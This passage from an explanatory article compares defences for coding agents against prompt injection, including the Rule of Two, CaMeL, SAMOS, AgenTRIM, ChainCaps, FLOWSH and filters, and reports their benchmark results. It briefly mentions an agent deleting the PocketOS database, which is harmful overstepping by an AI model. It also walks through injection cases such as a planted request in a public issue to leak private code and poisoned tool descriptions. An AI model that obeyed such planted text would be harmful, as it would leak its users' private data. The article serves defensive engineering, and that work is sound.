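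The rule is less clear about ordinary edits. Read literally, property C covers every file edit, and editing files is most of what a coding agent does. A sensible interpretation is that edits in a disposable copy of the project don't count until someone merges them.

Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. As far as anyone has reported, for example, the agent that deleted the PocketOS database had read no attacker's text, so it had only properties B and C and complied with the rule.

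### CaMeL's two models

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so reading one public issue gives the agent property A for the rest of it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead. An agent can then read strangers' text, use private data and publish in the same task, provided that private data never goes anywhere it isn't allowed to go.

CaMeL divides the work between two models, a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The planning model never reads what the tools return. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, for example to summarise an issue, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no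 tools and can only return an answer.

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits all of their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it.

Planted text can still influence the quarantined model's answers, and those answers can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step that the planning model didn't write.

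### One bug report through CaMeL

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the code causing public issue 214, fix it in the private `billing-api` repository, open a pull request there and tell the reporter that a fix is coming. The planning model might write a six-step program.

| Step | Carried out by | Labels on the data | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read issue 214 | Issue tool | Untrusted, public | Passes, because the issue is public |
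| 2. Extract a description of the fault | Quarantined model | Untrusted, public | None, because this step calls no outside tool |
| 3. Find the matching code in `billing-api` | Repository tool | Untrusted, staff only | Passes, because the developer may read the code |
| 4. Write a correction | Quarantined model | Untrusted, staff only | None |
| 5. Open a pull request in `billing-api` | Repository tool | Untrusted, staff only | Passes, because only staff can read it and they review it before merging |
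| 6. Post "A fix is coming" under the issue | Issue tool | Trusted, public | Passes, because the sentence comes from the plan |

Suppose the issue also contains a planted request to post the company's private code. The planning model never reads the request, so the program has no step for it. The quarantined model reads the request and might follow it, but the most it can do is return a misleading description of the fault.

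The policy check starts to matter if the developer wants the agent to explain the fault to the reporter. The quarantined model then has to write the explanation after reading the code, so the explanation inherits the staff-only label and the check blocks the post. This prevents a leak, but it also blocks a legitimate explanation until the developer approves it.

CaMeL leaves two risks in this example. The quarantined model writes the correction after reading the attacker's text, so the correction could contain a deliberate flaw, and colleagues still have to review it. The planning model also trusts the tool descriptions. If one is poisoned, the plan may be harmful and only the policy checks could stop it, so a company using CaMeL would still need to pin its servers' descriptions.

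### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and hundreds of versions of those tasks with planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%.

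CaMeL's benefit depended heavily on the model. It cut the rate of successful attacks from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the rate was only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and zero with GPT-5.5. Even for the strongest models, CaMeL adds protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

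The few attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. One agent included text from a tool in its instructions to a second agent, whose planning model then treated the text as a trusted request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. Developers whose coding agents delegate work to other agents would need the same separation.

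A major drawback of CaMeL is that agents complete fewer tasks with it. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planning reduces the loss.

Even these figures understate the drawbacks of the full design, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the checks on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In the issue 214 example, a company without policy checks would keep the fixed plan but lose the protection against putting private code in the reply.

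*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a test of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the rival system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own set-up, which may have lowered its score.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. For sensitive work, a developer would probably rather pay nearly three times as much than use an agent that fails at the task.

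Someone also has to document each tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to process results it will never read. Each tool needs this only once, and Rai's experiment showed that the documentation helps ordinary scripts too.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label tracking also misses some cases in which a value reveals a secret without being copied from it. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that labels always follow the data. With checks on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with checks off, and attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs where they were attempted. CaMeL's halved score therefore looks more like a weakness of one implementation than an unavoidable result of such checks, at least for banking tasks.

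### SAMOS, AgenTRIM and ChainCaps

CaMeL replaces the way an agent plans its work. Three systems from 2026 control the agent's tool calls but leave its planning unchanged, so they are easier to add to an existing MCP setup.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), describes SAMOS, a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. Each tool has one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for what it writes, and each label is either high or low. The gateway also keeps a session label that changes as the agent uses tools. In the GitHub leak, reading a public issue makes the session public, so the gateway refuses the agent's later attempt to read a private repository.

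This stops the leak at the same point as the one-repository rule, and it would stop the legitimate invoice fix there too. The labels also fit GitHub's server poorly, because one tool reads files from both public and private repositories. Ntousakis proposes splitting that tool in two or having it report how confidential each result is. The server's developer would have to make either change.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), from Fujitsu's research arm, limits which tools an agent can use at each step. It classes tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. If the agent proposes only reading, it keeps all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only changes, it gets just the tools it named, and a second model judges each call. If it proposes both, it has to read first. An agent reading a bank statement that contains planted instructions therefore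 has no payment tool available at that moment.

The judging model receives only a short summary of the task's progress and none of the agent's reasoning. But another model writes that summary partly from tool output, so planted text could still influence the judge indirectly, whereas CaMeL's planning model receives nothing derived from tool output.

To counter tool poisoning, AgenTRIM also runs each tool in a controlled environment before deployment and writes a new description based on what the tool did. In a test where poisoned descriptions drew other tools into the attack, no attacks succeeded with the new descriptions. This method removes hidden instructions without anyone having to recognise them, but a tool could behave well during the trial and badly later.

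ChainCaps attaches permissions to data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, built it as an MCP proxy that gives each value a list of the places it may still go. When the agent combines values, the result may go only where all of them could. Suppose that a public issue may go to the user, `billing-api` or `web-client`, while private code may go only to the user or `billing-api`. A text based on both may go to

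{user, `billing-api`, `web-client`} ∩ {user, `billing-api`} = {user, `billing-api`}.

Each tool can shorten the list further but cannot lengthen it, so the proxy will not let the agent post the private code in `web-client`, however many times the agent summarises or rewrites it. Unlike SAMOS, ChainCaps lets the agent read both repositories and correct the invoice calculation, and blocks only the public post. A developer who wants to publish something can issue a signed permission that works once, for that data and that destination.

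The table shows how each system performed in its developers' own tests.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | One case, the GitHub leak | Leak blocked | Not measured |
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 24.3% and 2.3% | 71.1% and 77.1% |
| ChainCaps | 82 tasks with five models | 25–68% and 0–4.8% | 100% and 96–100% |

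Agents completed more tasks with AgenTRIM, which is unusual for a security measure. The progress summaries seem to have caused this, since they keep the agent from repeating the same call, and completion dropped when the researchers removed them. AgenTRIM also increased the waiting time to about 1.8 times as long and doubled the cost. Most of the attacks that still succeeded only involved getting the agent to visit a web page, which counts as reading. This is a serious exception for a coding agent with private code, because a web request can carry data out.

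ChainCaps' results depend on the quality of the manifests, the files that describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, when experts wrote the manifests, it blocked every attack and completed every harmless task. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and completed only half of the harmless tasks. A checklist raised these figures to 90.9% and 100%.

Writing good manifests takes time. If a company uses 30 servers with 20 tools each, someone has to describe

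30 × 20 = 600 tools,

and revise the descriptions whenever a tool changes. The work would be more bearable if each server's publisher did it once for everybody, but a dishonest publisher could then give its own tools generous permissions.

Long sessions are another problem for ChainCaps. It cannot tell which part of the context influenced the model's next output, so it applies the restrictions of everything the model has read. After opening one confidential file, an agent may be unable to publish even unrelated work. ChainCaps wrongly stopped 45% of a harder set of harmless tasks, and resetting the restrictions between tasks reduced this to 20%. The 96–100% completion rate in the table, measured on 26 harmless tasks, is therefore probably too optimistic for a full working day.

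These tests differ too much for us to rank the systems from them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate such controls, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, user burden and delays as well as blocked attacks.

### Why coding is harder than booking a hotel

Booking a hotel takes predictable steps, so a planning model can write them out before it knows which hotels are available. But a coding agent often has to choose its next step based on what it has just read. An error message may point to a missing package, the package's documentation may specify a newer version of the language, and upgrading may break another test.

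In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks happened because it set the plan before seeing the data. Partway through, the agent discovered that it needed an action the program didn't include. A program can include a loop that edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass, but the loop can't fix a fault in `shared-library` if the planning model provided only for changes to `billing-api`.

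Longer plans can cover more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a desktop computer, a similarly unpredictable setting. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo. But longer plans still can't cover every possible error message.

Alternatively, the quarantined model could choose the next command after reading the error. That would restore the agent's flexibility, but an attacker who can write the error message could then choose the command. The designer has to decide how many options to give the model that reads untrusted text, since each extra option makes the agent more useful but also easier to misuse.

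In some coding tasks, the untrusted text is the assignment itself. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a test set in which the GitHub issues the agent has to fix contain attackers' instructions. The agent can't ignore an issue, because it has the only description of the bug.

The shell can also read private files, change them and send them out, so a single risk label for the whole tool is a poor guide to what any particular command does. AgenTRIM would have to treat either every shell command as high-risk or none of them. ChainCaps' remaining failures were concentrated in scripts and shell commands, whose effects its proxy cannot fully observe.

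### Labels inside the shell

Microsoft researchers and others bring data tracking to the shell in *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026). They argue that nobody can reliably predict from a shell command's text what it will do, so their system runs the command in a sandbox and observes which files and network addresses it reads.

FLOWSH keeps file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes. It applies them automatically if the labels show they are safe. Otherwise, the user can accept or reject them as a group. A network request can't be undone, so FLOWSH checks each one before it leaves. A command that has read only public files can contact an outside website without approval, while one that has read a confidential design document cannot.

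The labels stay with the files after the session ends. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and then writes an `AGENTS.md` file, the file is still marked untrusted when an agent next opens it. This addresses the persistence that Forever Security and NVIDIA demonstrated, but only for files written through FLOWSH. A file that a browser saves to the Downloads folder, for example, doesn't get a label.

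On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH needed 22.5 times fewer approvals for each completed task than a permissive sandbox. If a developer would otherwise answer 90 requests, that leaves

90 ÷ 22.5 = 4.

The agent completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. On 17 office-type tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals and completed 7.9 points fewer tasks.

Users of current products would save fewer approvals than this suggests, because Kim and colleagues made the permissive sandbox require approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe, whereas Codex runs most sandboxed commands without approval. The security result is more impressive. No attack succeeded in 19 attack cases with no approvals, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. For coding, FLOWSH looks like the most promising of these designs, because it lets the agent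 react freely to what it reads and restricts only the effects of its actions.

### Filters that look for attacks

A filter is meant to detect planted instructions and then remove them or stop the agent. It needs no labels or manifests and can work with almost any agent. However, filters usually do much worse against attackers who study them and adapt than against a fixed set of known attacks. Garby and colleagues call the approach an arms race, in which attackers respond to each new detector by finding a way around it.

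Filters can also reduce an agent's usefulness more than the designs meant to replace them do. In the AgentDojo tests by Betser and colleagues, an injection detector reduced successful attacks from 24.3% to 5.0%, but it also stopped the agent from using much ordinary text, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 71.1% to 40.6%.

A lightweight filter is still useful as an extra layer of defense, but it is a poor reason to give the agent more access, because any attack that gets past it can use everything the agent can.

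### What developers can use now

Kim and colleagues say today's coding agents rely mainly on approvals and sandboxes. Google DeepMind's researchers have released code for CaMeL, and Jiang and colleagues have released code for ChainCaps, so a company can try either. Both need considerable work on policies, output formats or manifests before they are useful.

Some products already use simpler versions of these ideas. Claude Code shields its reviewing model from tool results, much as CaMeL shields its planning model, and the author filter in GitHub's Agentic Workflows resembles the setup Meta recommends for internal coding agents. These features are easier to adopt because nobody has to label individual pieces of data.

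A team can apply the Rule of Two today, without new software, by listing what each agent reads, sees and can change. Meta suggests MCP tools could eventually declare which of the three properties they involve, so a host could automatically refuse a dangerous combination or ask for approval. That would require new labels in MCP and a reason for hosts to trust them.
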